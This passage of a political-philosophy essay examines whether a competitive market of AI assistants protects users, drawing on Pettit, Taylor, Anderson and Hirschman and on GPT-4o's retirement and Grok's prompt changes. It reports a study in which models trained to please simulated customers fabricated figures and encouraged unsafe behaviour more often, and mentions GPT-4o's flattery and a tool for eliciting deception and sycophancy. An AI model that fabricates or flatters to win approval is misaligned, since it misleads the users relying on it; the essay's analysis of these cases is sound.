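After training, the rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news story had reported at least 78. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased.

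El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent, so training had made the descriptions more appealing to human buyers too.

These effects are modest, and most messages still had none of the problems measured. The disinformation test was also narrow, since it counted any figure that wasn't in the source and missed false claims without numbers. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18 and 19 percent on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

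The experiment does not meet the assumption that users can judge what they are choosing. The simulated customers saw two sales pitches but not the product information behind them, so a model could win them over with an invented detail without penalty. In the doctor's market, an assistant that misled her would lose her to a more honest one. El and Zou accept that real users may know enough to punish fabrication, which would make the problem smaller.

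In *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2026) argues that competitive pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for aligning them. One of his examples is Petri, an AI agent that tries to draw out deception, sycophancy and other faults from other models in realistic conversations. Tests like these could help users judge some of what they can't judge for themselves, but only if users see the results before they choose.

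## The republican objection: power that its holder can use at will

In the doctor's market, competition makes both drug companies give honest advice. Republicans also ask whether either company could stop whenever it liked. In their view, people are not free if they are treated well only because someone more powerful chooses to treat them well.

### The kindly master

The idea goes back to ancient Rome, where a free person was someone without a master. Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who did most to revive it, often illustrates it with an enslaved man whose kind master lets him spend his days as he likes. If freedom means the absence of interference, as many liberals think, the man is free for as long as this lasts. Pettit argues that he is not free at all, because he can do what he wants only because his master permits it. The man also has good reason to stay in his master's favour,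 and Pettit treats this need for ingratiation as a mark of unfreedom, as Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*.

Pettit calls the master's power domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone who can choose between X, Y and Z suffers interference if another agent removes one of these options, replaces it (for instance by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. Domination requires only the power to interfere, not its use. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time, so she has what he calls latitude but not liberty.

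Someone can also interfere with a person without dominating her. Suppose a woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it back immediately and he refuses, he is interfering on her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her. But if he had taken the key on his own initiative because he was worried about her health, he would dominate her despite his good intentions, since she would have no control over what he did with it.

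Pettit thinks that power of this kind clearly makes a person unfree when it extends to the basic liberties, though not every such power does. The basic liberties are the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, such as communicating, associating with others, moving house and making contracts, and they vary with culture and technology. People have enough protection, he says, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They may need no protection against trivial penalties, and social pressure can sometimes protect them as well as a law does.

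The Romans distinguished *dominium*, the domination of one private party by another, from *imperium*, domination by the state. A state limits private domination by enforcing laws, but the power it needs for this could let it dominate its citizens too. Pettit argues that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, through elections, protest and, in the last resort, revolution. The users of an AI assistant have no such control over its provider.

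### What a provider can do to its users

A provider can interfere with its users in every way on Pettit's list. It can withdraw a model, put a different one behind the same name, or have an assistant describe some options misleadingly. In the town of 100 people, 30 wanted an assistant that doesn't present death as a treatment. Even if their provider respects them and has no plans to change the assistant, it could do so tomorrow without their consent. On Pettit's definition, then, they have the assistant they want only because the provider allows it.

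Several writers have applied republican ideas to AI. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms dominate people because they can influence what people think and do without having to answer to them. He acknowledges that his evidence that this influence does harm is mixed, but his argument concerns the power itself. He also describes how OpenAI cut off Victor Miller's access to ChatGPT when Miller used it to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton grants that this may have been reasonable, but he objects to a private company making a decision about an election.

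Maas follows Pettit more closely in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, arguing that even seemingly innocent AI systems can dominate people, because people increasingly depend on them for their basic liberties. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation from Delft, argues that developers in sectors such as healthcare dominate the direct and indirect users of their systems. It attributes this partly to the systems' technical limitations and partly to who has the power to make decisions.

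The republican argument may count too much as domination. A café can stop serving its best soup whenever it likes, and nobody thinks it dominates its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination", because if domination is everywhere, it is hardly worth complaining about. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues against Pettit that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, then markets put most people alive today in the position of slaves, which is a reason to doubt the theory.

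Pettit can partly answer this by appealing to his basic liberties. The café's customers can eat something else, and their standing in society doesn't depend on whether they can get the soup. The same is true of someone who uses an assistant for recipes. The complaint is much more serious for someone who runs her business through an assistant or relies on it to learn her legal rights.

### GPT-4o and Grok

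On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the main model in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. The company restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model.

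On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose the model on any given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still many people. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking public promises about the model's future and giving too little notice, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

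Users could move to another company, but no other company had GPT-4o, and OpenAI had never released it for download. It remained available through the API, which lets developers pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to keep it by making their own versions. But anyone who used the API for this still depended on OpenAI, which had said only that there were no changes to the API "at this time".

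OpenAI may well have been right to retire the model, which was known for flattering people. If so, it acted like the friend who takes the key out of concern for the drinker's health. The republican complaint is that users had no say over when the model was retired, how much warning they got or what they could take with them. A republican can make this complaint without holding that a company must run every old model forever.

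Grok's provider, xAI, changed the model's instructions while people continued to use it. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including one about a baseball player's earnings. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

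In early July the published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted the line and apologised a few days later, blaming instructions that had been live for 16 hours.

Users of GPT-4o knew what they were losing, but Grok's users could find out about the February and May changes only from strange answers or from somebody who got hold of the prompt. They could then switch to another assistant, but people reading X would still see Grok's replies in public threads. Publishing the prompts made the July change easier to spot but gave users no power to stop it. If xAI's account is right, an employee acting alone could alter what Grok told everyone, so its users depended on the goodwill of individual employees as well as on company policy.

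### The republican defence of markets

Some republicans think markets protect people well against domination. Adam Smith observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one. Pettit (2006), in *Freedom in the market*, argues that republican freedom places important constraints on property, exchange and regulation, but he shares Smith's view that a market can reduce dependence. In a well-functioning labour market, he says, a worker whose employer interferes with her arbitrarily can work for someone else, so she is at nobody's mercy.

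In his earlier book *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit makes the same point about sellers. If one seller undercuts another, the second can cut its price in reply, so neither has lasting power over the other. He adds that this holds only "short of great differences in bargaining power". OpenAI can do without any one subscriber far more easily than a subscriber who has built her work around GPT-4o can do without OpenAI. The defence therefore depends on how easily she can switch to another provider.

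Taylor (2013) argues in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that republicans should be much more enthusiastic about competition. His example of market power is the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which was nearly the only employer in Butte, Montana. A company in that position can underpay its workers, mistreat them and favour some over others, because they have nowhere else to go. If there were many employers and moving cost nothing, competition would protect workers as it protects Nozick's carpenter. A firm could not interfere with its workers at will, because no single firm would set the wage, and it could not interfere with impunity, because they would leave.

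Taylor compares this with a constitution. Like laws, competitive prices are public and apply to everyone, and no group, not even a majority, can manipulate them for its own purposes. He concedes that nobody debates and enacts prices as a parliament does laws. But a democratic people may choose to leave some decisions to a mechanism it doesn't control, as when a lottery allocates school places.

Other republicans, such as Nien-hê Hsieh, want workers to have a right to contest decisions inside the firm. Taylor answers that such voice gives discretion to union leaders or officials, who can misuse it as employers can. He would keep voice for cases like Butte if the state can't establish competition there. Elsewhere he relies on exit, and he wants the state to pay for it so that poorer people can leave too.

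Employers would still have some discretion under this arrangement, since somebody has to assign the day's tasks. Taylor compares accepting it to ordering *omakase*, a meal of the chef's choice, in a sushi restaurant. The chef doesn't dominate you if you expect to enjoy the meal, you could easily have eaten elsewhere, and you both understand the limits, such as that he may not serve you a burrito. A user who lets a provider decide how its assistant handles hard questions is in much the same position. Grok went outside the understood limits when it answered a question about baseball with remarks about South Africa.

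*Exit Left* (Taylor 2017) applies the argument to the drinks cabinet. If many people offered to guard the key for a fee, the drinker would hardly need to give instructions, because she could dismiss any guard who did the job badly. The threat of dismissal would also make the guards listen to her complaints. Exit works this way only if the law permits it, people have the means to leave, and the powerful party loses something when they do.

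That last condition may help explain OpenAI's two decisions. In August 2025 many paying customers were angry at once, and the company gave way within a day. Six months later, few of its users still chose GPT-4o, so it had much less to lose. If so, protest worked while customers could credibly threaten to leave, as Taylor would predict. But the same explanation suggests that exit does little for a minority whose departure would barely affect the provider.

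### Taylor's policies for AI

Taylor wrote about workers, families and citizens. His policies for workers have fairly natural counterparts for people who use AI.

| Taylor's policy for workers | A counterpart for AI users |
|---|---|
| Antitrust action against employers who collude | Action against providers that collude or shut out smaller rivals |
| Public information about rights and jobs | Independent tests of model values, and notice before they change |
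| Vouchers for moving to another town | Help with the cost of changing provider, and a right to take one's data along |
| Grants to start a business | Grants of computing power to groups that want to adapt or train a model |
| An unconditional basic income | A decent way to manage without any commercial provider |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) proposes something close to the third of these policies: users should be able to take the context an assistant has built up about them to a new provider, as they can keep a phone number when they change carrier. This would reduce the switching cost, which is what a user loses in money, time, data, habit or attachment by changing provider, but it would not have given GPT-4o's users the same model somewhere else.

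Nozick's minimal state could not pay for these policies, so a market pluralist who accepts Taylor's defence has to give up the minimal state, as Taylor does.

The defence is weaker when the product is a set of values. Wages protect workers in Taylor's model because a rival can match them exactly. A rival can easily match an assistant's price, but its values and manner are harder to copy. Taylor notes that hospitals have more power over nurses when the hospitals differ, for instance in location or safety record. By the same reasoning, the more distinctive providers become, the more power each has over the people who want what only it offers. Market pluralism promises this kind of variety. If only one provider agrees to serve the town's ten dissenters, they get the assistant they want but have no other provider to switch to.

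### Leaving each master and still needing one

Other republicans think Taylor looks for domination in the wrong place. Alex Gourevitch, who studied the nineteenth-century American labour movement, argues that workers who own no land, tools or factories can leave any particular employer but still have to work for one, so they have "many masters" instead of one. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan 2022) develops this idea of structural domination, in which people depend on a whole class of owners because of how property is distributed.

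Pettit and those who agree with him reply that only agents can dominate. An economic structure may give an employer power over a worker, but the employer, not the structure, dominates her. Even so, a law that made it easier to leave each employer would not remove her need to find another, whether or not that need is called domination.

Bryan starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's test of whether someone has an acceptable alternative. An option fails the test if it is both worse than the present one and particularly bad. Someone who uses an assistant to plan holidays clearly has an acceptable alternative, because she can go back to guidebooks. Many people could likewise still give up AI without losing much.

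Some people could not earn a living without an AI assistant. A translator, for example, might earn $3,000 a month with the help of any of three assistants. Without one, she would be too slow to compete and would earn $1,200, which isn't enough to live on. Switching assistants costs her $200 in lost time, so any one provider can make her worse off by up to $200 before she leaves. If all three raised their prices together, they could take up to $1,800 a month from her before she would do better without them. A right to take her data with her would lower the cost of switching, but it wouldn't reduce the amount the three providers could take by acting together.

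Taylor could answer that no provider can take the $1,800 as long as the three compete. The user can also keep accounts with all three, which economists call multi-homing, whereas most workers can't divide their time among several employers. If she sends each text to whichever assistant handles it best, she is much like Smith's tradesman and loses very little when one of them changes.

Competition protects her less against limits that all three providers share. If all three decline to translate erotic novels, perhaps because the same payment companies would object, she can't escape the rule by switching, and she can't do without an assistant. So when people need an assistant but no particular one, having several providers reduces each provider's power over them, but they still depend on the providers as a group.

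Bryan also argues that reasonable alternatives are not enough. A worker who uses one of Taylor's grants to start a software business no longer needs an employer, but she may need Apple and Google to accept her app in their stores and let customers find it. Bryan therefore asks how far people need others' permission to earn a living, and whether they have any control that forces those people to consider their interests.

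Many providers with unusual values would do badly on this test. A church that rents its model from a large company is in the position of the app developer. Its members can leave for another church's assistant, but if both churches rent from the same company, one decision by that company can change both assistants. Bryan recalls Cohen's example of a garment worker who owns her sewing machine but can use it only under a capitalist's direction. A user who owns her exported data, or a church that owns its instructions, is in a similar position if what they own is useless without somebody else's model.

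A model that people can download protects them better from this power. No company can recall or rewrite a copy on someone's own computer, so its owner can keep the model's values as they are without anyone's permission. She still needs suitable hardware, and as her copy falls behind newer models, she will depend on companies to release another one she can download.

Neither kind of exit helps people who never chose the system, such as the patients of a hospital that uses it. Hamilton makes a similar point about social media algorithms, arguing that people who leave a platform still live under the laws and politicians that its remaining users help to choose.

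### Could the state become the master?

If exit is not enough, the obvious remedy is state control of providers. The republican Frank Lovett, whom Taylor quotes, warns that a state powerful enough to police every private relationship "might itself become a great source of domination". Taylor thinks even his own policies carry this risk. Antitrust officials have to choose whom to prosecute. A state that spends more has to collect more, which gives tax officials more power. Interest groups also gain more from capturing a government that can do more, as Kukathas feared.

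AI gives this worry some force. A licensing office that could reject a model for its values would have the same power over every provider that each provider now has over its users. The blog post *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* warns that someone with privileged access to the AI systems used in administration and law enforcement could overwhelm the checks that normally restrain a government. It also warns that a company could dictate terms to governments that depend on its AI, so weak states are not safe either.

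Pettit would answer that a state under the equal control of its citizens does not dominate them. Simpson thinks this answer fails. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave together, though none could alone. The slave still depends on their goodwill, since they could change their minds and combine, and Pettit says that goodwill is no protection. Citizens depend on one another in the same way. If they are strong enough together to resist the government, they are strong enough to overpower any one citizen. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, and that freedom has to rest partly on people's civic virtue.

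The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a group has the relevant power only if its members are organised or already poised to act together. A classroom of students could in theory drive out their professor, but no student can count on the others to join in, so on this view they don't dominate the professor. The same reply limits the claim that providers dominate users as a group. Three companies that merely could agree to exclude an opinion are like the students, while three that already follow a common industry policy are much closer to having that power.

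Some rules also require far less state discretion than others. A law could require providers to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model or substantially changing its values, to let users export their data, and to publish their system prompts. Officials would still have to decide which changes are substantial, but not whether the new values were better than the old ones. The notice rule would have given GPT-4o's users another 75 days to prepare, although OpenAI could still have retired the model afterwards.

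## The egalitarian objection: unequal power to bargain and to leave

Egalitarians object to market pluralism because an equal right to leave is worth more to some people than to others, and often worth least to those whom a community or company treats worst. If the law gave every user 90 days' notice before a model disappeared, a law firm could spend that time testing other models and moving its files. A man who uses a free assistant on an old phone to write to the benefits office might have no money for a subscription elsewhere and no idea how to compare the alternatives.

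### Why the worst treated may be least able to leave

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin makes this argument about cultural and religious groups in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early or under pressure, and grow up expecting to defer to men. These conditions give women good reasons to leave but also make leaving harder. Someone who left school at 12 may have more to escape than her brother and less chance of earning a living afterwards. Okin concludes that women in this position are not really free to leave, even if they have the same formal right as men. A woman who can't leave also has less influence within the group, because she can't credibly threaten to go.

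Anne Phillips's *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007) describes the practical obstacles to leaving in Britain, where the government's Forced Marriage Unit was handling about 350 cases a year. A woman whose husband had brought her from abroad could not claim most public funds in her own right until she had permission to stay indefinitely. That took at least two years, and she relied on her husband to apply. Others left with the unit's help but later returned to their families because they were lonely. Some of them contacted the unit again when the pressure to marry resumed.

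The British philosopher Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), sorts the costs of leaving by what a liberal state may do about them. As Phillips explains, Barry calls a cost intrinsic if it is part of losing membership, as when the Catholic Church excommunicates someone. Associative costs arise when other people use freedoms the state must allow them, for example when parents stop speaking to a daughter who has married outside their faith. External costs are those the state may reduce. It can forbid an employer to sack workers for leaving his church and make a group compensate former members whom its boycott has ruined.

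In an extract reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike 2003), Barry says that a group may make membership depend on obeying unequal rules, but may not impose "gratuitous losses" on people who leave. He compares some modern defenders of exit to the princes of the Peace of Augsburg, the sixteenth-century settlement that let subjects who rejected their ruler's religion emigrate, but only after paying off their debts to him, which some could not afford to do.

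Phillips thinks the question should be who is actually able to leave, whereas Barry's classification helps a government decide when to act. A devout Catholic may find excommunication almost unbearable, but Barry can't call the cost excessive, because the Church is entitled to impose it.

### Kukathas's answer

Kukathas would deny that these losses make anyone unfree, since he thinks how much people would lose by leaving doesn't affect whether they are free to leave. He also disputes the claim about who leaves, arguing that powerful people stay because the arrangements suit them, while the poor and powerless often go. Phillips quotes his remark that "Amish elders do not commonly defect", and Kukathas adds that the world's refugee camps aren't full of political elites.

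Okin's claim is about who is able to leave, so the point about who does leave, though fair, doesn't answer it. Suppose 40 women and one elder want to leave a village, and the elder and eight of the women manage to leave. Nearly all those who left are women, as Kukathas would expect, but four in five of the women who wanted to leave are still there.

Phillips rejects the idea that a person is either wholly free to leave or not free at all, and she finds that English judges also moved away from it. In 1971 a court refused to annul the marriage of a 17-year-old Sikh girl who had first met her husband at the ceremony, because nobody had threatened her life, limb or liberty. In a 1983 case about a 19-year-old Hindu woman, the Court of Appeal asked whether pressure of any sort had overborne her mind, and it took account of her age and her financial dependence on her parents.

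The objection still stands if we accept Kukathas's definition of freedom, under which people are free to leave as long as nobody would stop them, however hard leaving would be. Market pluralism relies on exit to protect people from bad treatment, and a right to leave does little to protect someone for whom leaving is too hard. According to Phillips, even Kukathas accepts that people who leave a Hutterite colony have some moral and legal claim to a share of its common property, though he doubts that anyone could say how much.

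The egalitarian case is also weaker where leaving really is easy. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) discusses the philosopher Michael Otsuka's thought experiment about an enormous archipelago of societies. Otsuka suggests that if people had viable alternatives and still chose to live under a hierarchy, egalitarians would have to respect their choice and accept that society as legitimate. On this view, Okin and Kukathas disagree mainly about how much help people need before their alternatives are viable.

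### Anderson on the freedom to quit

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends relational equality, the ideal that people should relate to one another as equals, with nobody in a position to command or look down on others. On this view, a worker who could easily find another job may still have a complaint about how her boss can treat her in this one.

Anderson's book *Private Government* applies this ideal to work. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, she uses the title phrase for arbitrary, unaccountable power over people, and she thinks only a small minority of workers have a viable exit from it. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more authority over a typist than a customer has over his grocer, because each can only take his business elsewhere.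 Anderson replies that this is like saying Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Managers can also demote people, cut their hours or give them the dirtiest jobs. And an American worker who quits usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so leaving may cost her more than being dismissed would.

Anderson (2015), in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, also criticises her fellow egalitarians for saying that workers get bad terms because they have too little bargaining power. She points out that most workers never bargain. A new employee gets a uniform, a mop or a key to her office, and somebody tells her when to turn up. Corporate, property and employment law have already settled most of the terms. Anderson therefore compares the state giving workers a new right to the Commissioner of Baseball defining the strike zone, while free-market critics treat it more like a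 fan reaching out and spoiling a catch.

AI users don't bargain either. They accept terms they can't change, and the law determines what those terms may contain. A market pluralist who says a notice rule interferes in a free market therefore has to answer Anderson's point that the law has shaped this market from the start. He could reply, correctly, that some legal rules leave more to people's own choices than others, but he would then have to defend each rule on its merits, not just call it the free-market one.

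Her comparison with dictatorship mostly doesn't carry over. Users can ignore an assistant's advice without losing pay, and the assistant can't send them home to change their clothes. They are more like the customer in Alchian and Demsetz's comparison than the typist. The comparison with dictatorship fits better when somebody else has chosen the system. If a call centre uses an AI model to grade its workers' calls, the model's values help decide who gets the good shifts, and workers can't leave the provider without leaving their jobs.

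Anderson's history of the argument for markets may matter more here. In seventeenth-century England, the Levellers spoke for artisans, shopkeepers and small farmers who had no master, and demanded that lords and commoners live under one law. These egalitarians welcomed free markets because they expected most people to end up working for themselves. The Industrial Revolution made that impossible for most workers, but people kept using the same argument to defend markets in which a few large firms employed nearly everyone. Defenders of market pluralism could make the same mistake if they assume many small, independent providers but the real ones all rent their models from three or four companies.

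### Whose values the market supplies

In a market, a group's influence depends on its money as well as its numbers. The ten dissenters in the town of 100 went without an assistant because they would pay only $500 a year between them, and providing one cost $1,000. They would each have had to pay $100 instead of $50. Ten surgeons could easily pay the extra $50 each, but ten people living on a basic pension might not be able to, though they want the assistant just as much.

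The leading assistants come in free versions and at several subscription prices, and paying usually buys higher limits and more capable models. It can also determine who keeps access to a model they are attached to. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, only paying subscribers could use it, so free users who had relied on it just as heavily did not get it back.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider earns $240 a year from each subscriber and $5 a year in advertising from each free user. Losing 48,000 free users would then reduce its revenue by as much as losing 1,000 subscribers. If each free user costs $6 a year to serve, the provider saves $1 a year for each one who leaves. Nozick's carpenter could get good terms because of what she added to any association that took her. Free users add very little, so Pettit's warning about great differences in bargaining power applies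 most to them. The revenue and cost figures omit some of their value, since some later subscribe and a large audience attracts business customers. But that gives the provider a reason to please the free users who are likely to subscribe.

People who speak a small language also usually get less informed and less accurate answers, because models learn from text and most text online is in a few languages. Using a model in a small language can cost more too. Companies that build products on a model typically pay by the token, a word or part of a word, and models often need more tokens for the same sentence in a language that was rare in their training. If a question takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in the small language, asking it in the small language costs three times as much.

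The result is similar to the one Okin describes. Members of the language community who learned English at school can choose among all the leading assistants, but someone who left school early may find that only one understands her properly. She probably also needs help with a doctor's letter more than they do.

### Will cheaper models solve the problem?

A market pluralist can reply that much of this neglect is temporary. The cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling fast. If the cost of serving the town's ten dissenters fell from $1,000 to $100, their $500 would cover it, and they would have their assistant without a subsidy or a vote.

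This reply is strong where people need an assistant that is good enough, but weaker where they need one as good as somebody else's. A tenant may have a better assistant than any landlord had two years ago and still lose a dispute because her landlord has this year's best. Relational egalitarians care about that gap even when everyone's service is improving. Lower running costs also don't add text in a language that has little of it, though they make it cheaper to translate and check new material.

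Personalisation makes it even cheaper to meet small demands, because adding a setting costs a company much less than building a new model. But a small group has few people to notice when its setting is wrong. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models they tested represented Mormons poorly. A setting named after a small group might give its members an outsider's idea of what they believe, and the provider would receive few complaints.

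Market pluralists can also question whether a government would serve the ten dissenters any better, since the ten would lose any vote in the town. A small rich group will usually do better in a market than in a vote, while a large poor group will do better in a vote because each member has the same number of votes as anyone else. The pensioners among the dissenters are few and poor, so they do badly in both unless somebody gives them a right or some money.

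### Subsidies, public models and users' unions

The simplest egalitarian remedy is to give everyone the same sum to spend on any lawful assistant. With a voucher of $100 a year, the ten dissenters could pay for theirs even at the original cost. A follower of Nozick would object that the state has no right to tax some people to pay for other people's advisers. A market pluralist who accepts taxation might still worry about officials deciding which assistants qualify, but letting people spend the voucher with any provider that obeys the general law would resolve this. The pluralist might also worry that taxpayers who believe assisted dying is murder would have to fund an assistant that recommends it. That worry would remain, as it does for most public spending.

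Some groups would need more than an equal voucher, but Barry gives egalitarians only partial support for providing it. He thinks fairness concerns people's shares of resources, and that what they do with a fair share is their own business. Someone with expensive tastes can't demand extra money to become as satisfied as people who are happy with sausages and beer. Barry treats beliefs the same way, arguing that a disability limits a person's opportunities, while a belief affects which of them she takes up. By that reasoning, the expense of making an assistant for a tiny sect doesn't entitle the sect to extra money. A woman who speaks only a language with few speakers has a much better claim, because other people's assistants are of little use to her whatever she believes.

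Phillips gives the sect a possible answer. A society's institutions often suit the majority's religion or customs, and people can fairly complain of that bias even if they knew about it when they chose to live differently. If the standard assistants reflect the majority's assumptions, the majority gets for nothing what the sect would have to buy. Phillips accepts that evenhandedness has practical limits, such as the number of languages a state can make official. The sect's complaint may therefore justify some help, but not an assistant of its own however much it costs.

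Governments could also pay for models that anyone may use or adapt. Market pluralists would object that a public assistant needs some way of handling questions about abortion, and that whoever is in power will be tempted to choose the answer. Executive Order 14319 gives them some support, since its definition of neutrality named only one ideology as a threat. The objection has less force against public funding for the materials others use to build assistants. A government could pay people to collect, translate and check text in small languages, and publish it for every provider to use. Officials would have to decide which languages to fund, but they wouldn't have to take a view on euthanasia.

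Finally, users could bargain as a group. Anderson notes that unionized workers are among the few who negotiate their contracts. In the invented example above, the provider could ignore one free user, but a threat by 48,000 to leave together would matter as much as the same threat from 1,000 subscribers, at least if each free user brought in more money than he cost. The group could ask for longer notice of changes, or for a setting that the provider would not otherwise offer because too few of them would use it to justify its cost.

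A market pluralist can't easily object to a users' union that people join freely, since joining is an exercise of free association. But such a union would struggle to fund itself. If it won 90 days' notice, users who had paid no dues would benefit too. American labour law deals with a similar problem by requiring employers to bargain in good faith with a union that their workers have elected, and in some places unions may make contracts under which all employees pay dues. Similar rules for AI would bind users who never wanted the union to speak for them, and Taylor's worry about the discretion of union leaders would apply to its officers. The officers might also give up what the ten dissenters want in return for a lower price for everybody else. The dissenters could then leave the union, but they would again have only $500 to bargain with.

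## The democratic objection: terms that a people should set together

Vouchers, public models and users' unions would help more people get an assistant that suits them. Democratic critics argue that even if everyone had one, AI systems could still do serious harm, because they also change things people share, such as public debate, courts and hospitals.

Applied to AI providers, their argument is that some effects of AI fall on everyone in a society, whichever assistant each person uses. People can't control these effects by each choosing an assistant separately, so if they are to govern themselves, they have to decide about them together, as equals.

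The last step draws on a common view of what democracy is for. In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) describes democracy as giving people a part in making the collective decisions that may affect them. Nozick denied that being affected by a decision entitles anyone to a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

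The example works because the choice is plainly hers. It is less clear who should decide how a town debates or whom a hospital treats first. A democratic critic can therefore rely on the narrower principle that people should make a decision together when it affects all of them and belongs to none of them in particular.

### A debate that nobody wanted

Suppose the town of 100 adults is about to vote on closing its hospital, and residents ask their assistants about the plan. A partisan assistant makes the best case for whatever the user already thinks, while a balanced one gives the strongest arguments on both sides. Every resident enjoys the partisan kind 2 points more. But each partisan assistant in use makes the town's debate a little angrier and worse informed, which leaves every resident, including its user, 0.1 points worse off.

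A resident who switches from a balanced assistant to a partisan one gains 2 points and loses 0.1, whatever her neighbours do, so all 100 switch. Each then gains 2 points but loses 10 to the bad debate, and ends up 8 points worse off than if everyone had kept a balanced assistant.

Changing provider doesn't help a resident, because she still lives in the town. Each resident has the assistant she considers the best available, so the market meets Bader's definition of a meta-utopia, although all 100 residents dislike the debate they have produced. Nozick raises the same kind of problem when he worries about parents each choosing their child's sex.

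A market pluralist can answer that the residents are free to make an agreement. If 21 of them promise to use balanced assistants, each gives up 2 points and gains 2.1 from the better debate. But any one of them would do better by breaking the promise while the others kept it, and people who never signed get the better debate without giving up anything. Twenty-one neighbours might manage it anyway, through a church or a school. In a country of 50 million where the bad debate left each person the same 10 points worse off, more than 10 million people would have to sign, whereas a law could bind everyone at once.

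The objection depends on the size of the shared effect. If every resident lost only 0.01 points from each partisan assistant, they would each lose 1 point in all, less than the 2 points they gained, and the town would do better not to intervene.

Other decisions can't be divided among users. Kevin Carson, an anarchist writer, argues that workplaces, public utilities and shared housing each have to follow a single policy. If the people there have no voice, he says, the owner sets the policy and everyone else can submit or leave. A hospital that uses AI to decide who gets its last intensive-care bed likewise needs a single ranking, even if five patients each bring an assistant that ranks her first.

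### Who is left to complain

Easy exit may also make it harder for people to act together. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman discusses Milton Friedman's proposal to give parents vouchers for private schools. Friedman thought parents could express their views of a school by moving their child, and so avoid "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them". When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality tend to notice and leave first. They would also have complained most effectively, so the families who stay lose their best advocates, and school officials may even welcome the drop in complaints.

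The same could happen to an AI provider. Suppose it has 1,000 users, of whom 50 test its answers, read its published rules and complain when something changes. If 30 of the 50 leave after a bad update, the provider loses 3 percent of its users but 60 percent of its informed critics. Once those 30 have an assistant they like, they may also lose interest in campaigning for rules that would protect the other 970.

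However, the people who leave first are not always the best advocates. Magness, in *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, asks what happens to a public school if vouchers cause its most racist parents to leave. In the American South of the late 1950s and early 1960s, some white parents wanted vouchers to keep their children in segregated schools. A school might be better off without their voice. Likewise, if the users who demand the most flattery leave a provider, the rest may get franker answers. But parents who left could still vote in local elections, and users who leave still take part in the town's debate.

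Some political scientists think that voice has little force without exit. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017) built a formal model in which a government gives way only to people whom it needs and who could leave. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, with little need for the family to ask. The model assumes that people with a common complaint have already organised, but being unable to leave can make them organise. For example, protests have often followed steep rises in the price of petrol, which many people can't do without.

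Hirschman thought the worst case lay between monopoly and full competition. If three car makers all sell unsafe cars, dissatisfied buyers can keep switching among them and none has to improve. Customers of a monopoly at least know they have to complain. A market with a few leading AI providers could have the same weakness.

### Nobody chooses the framework

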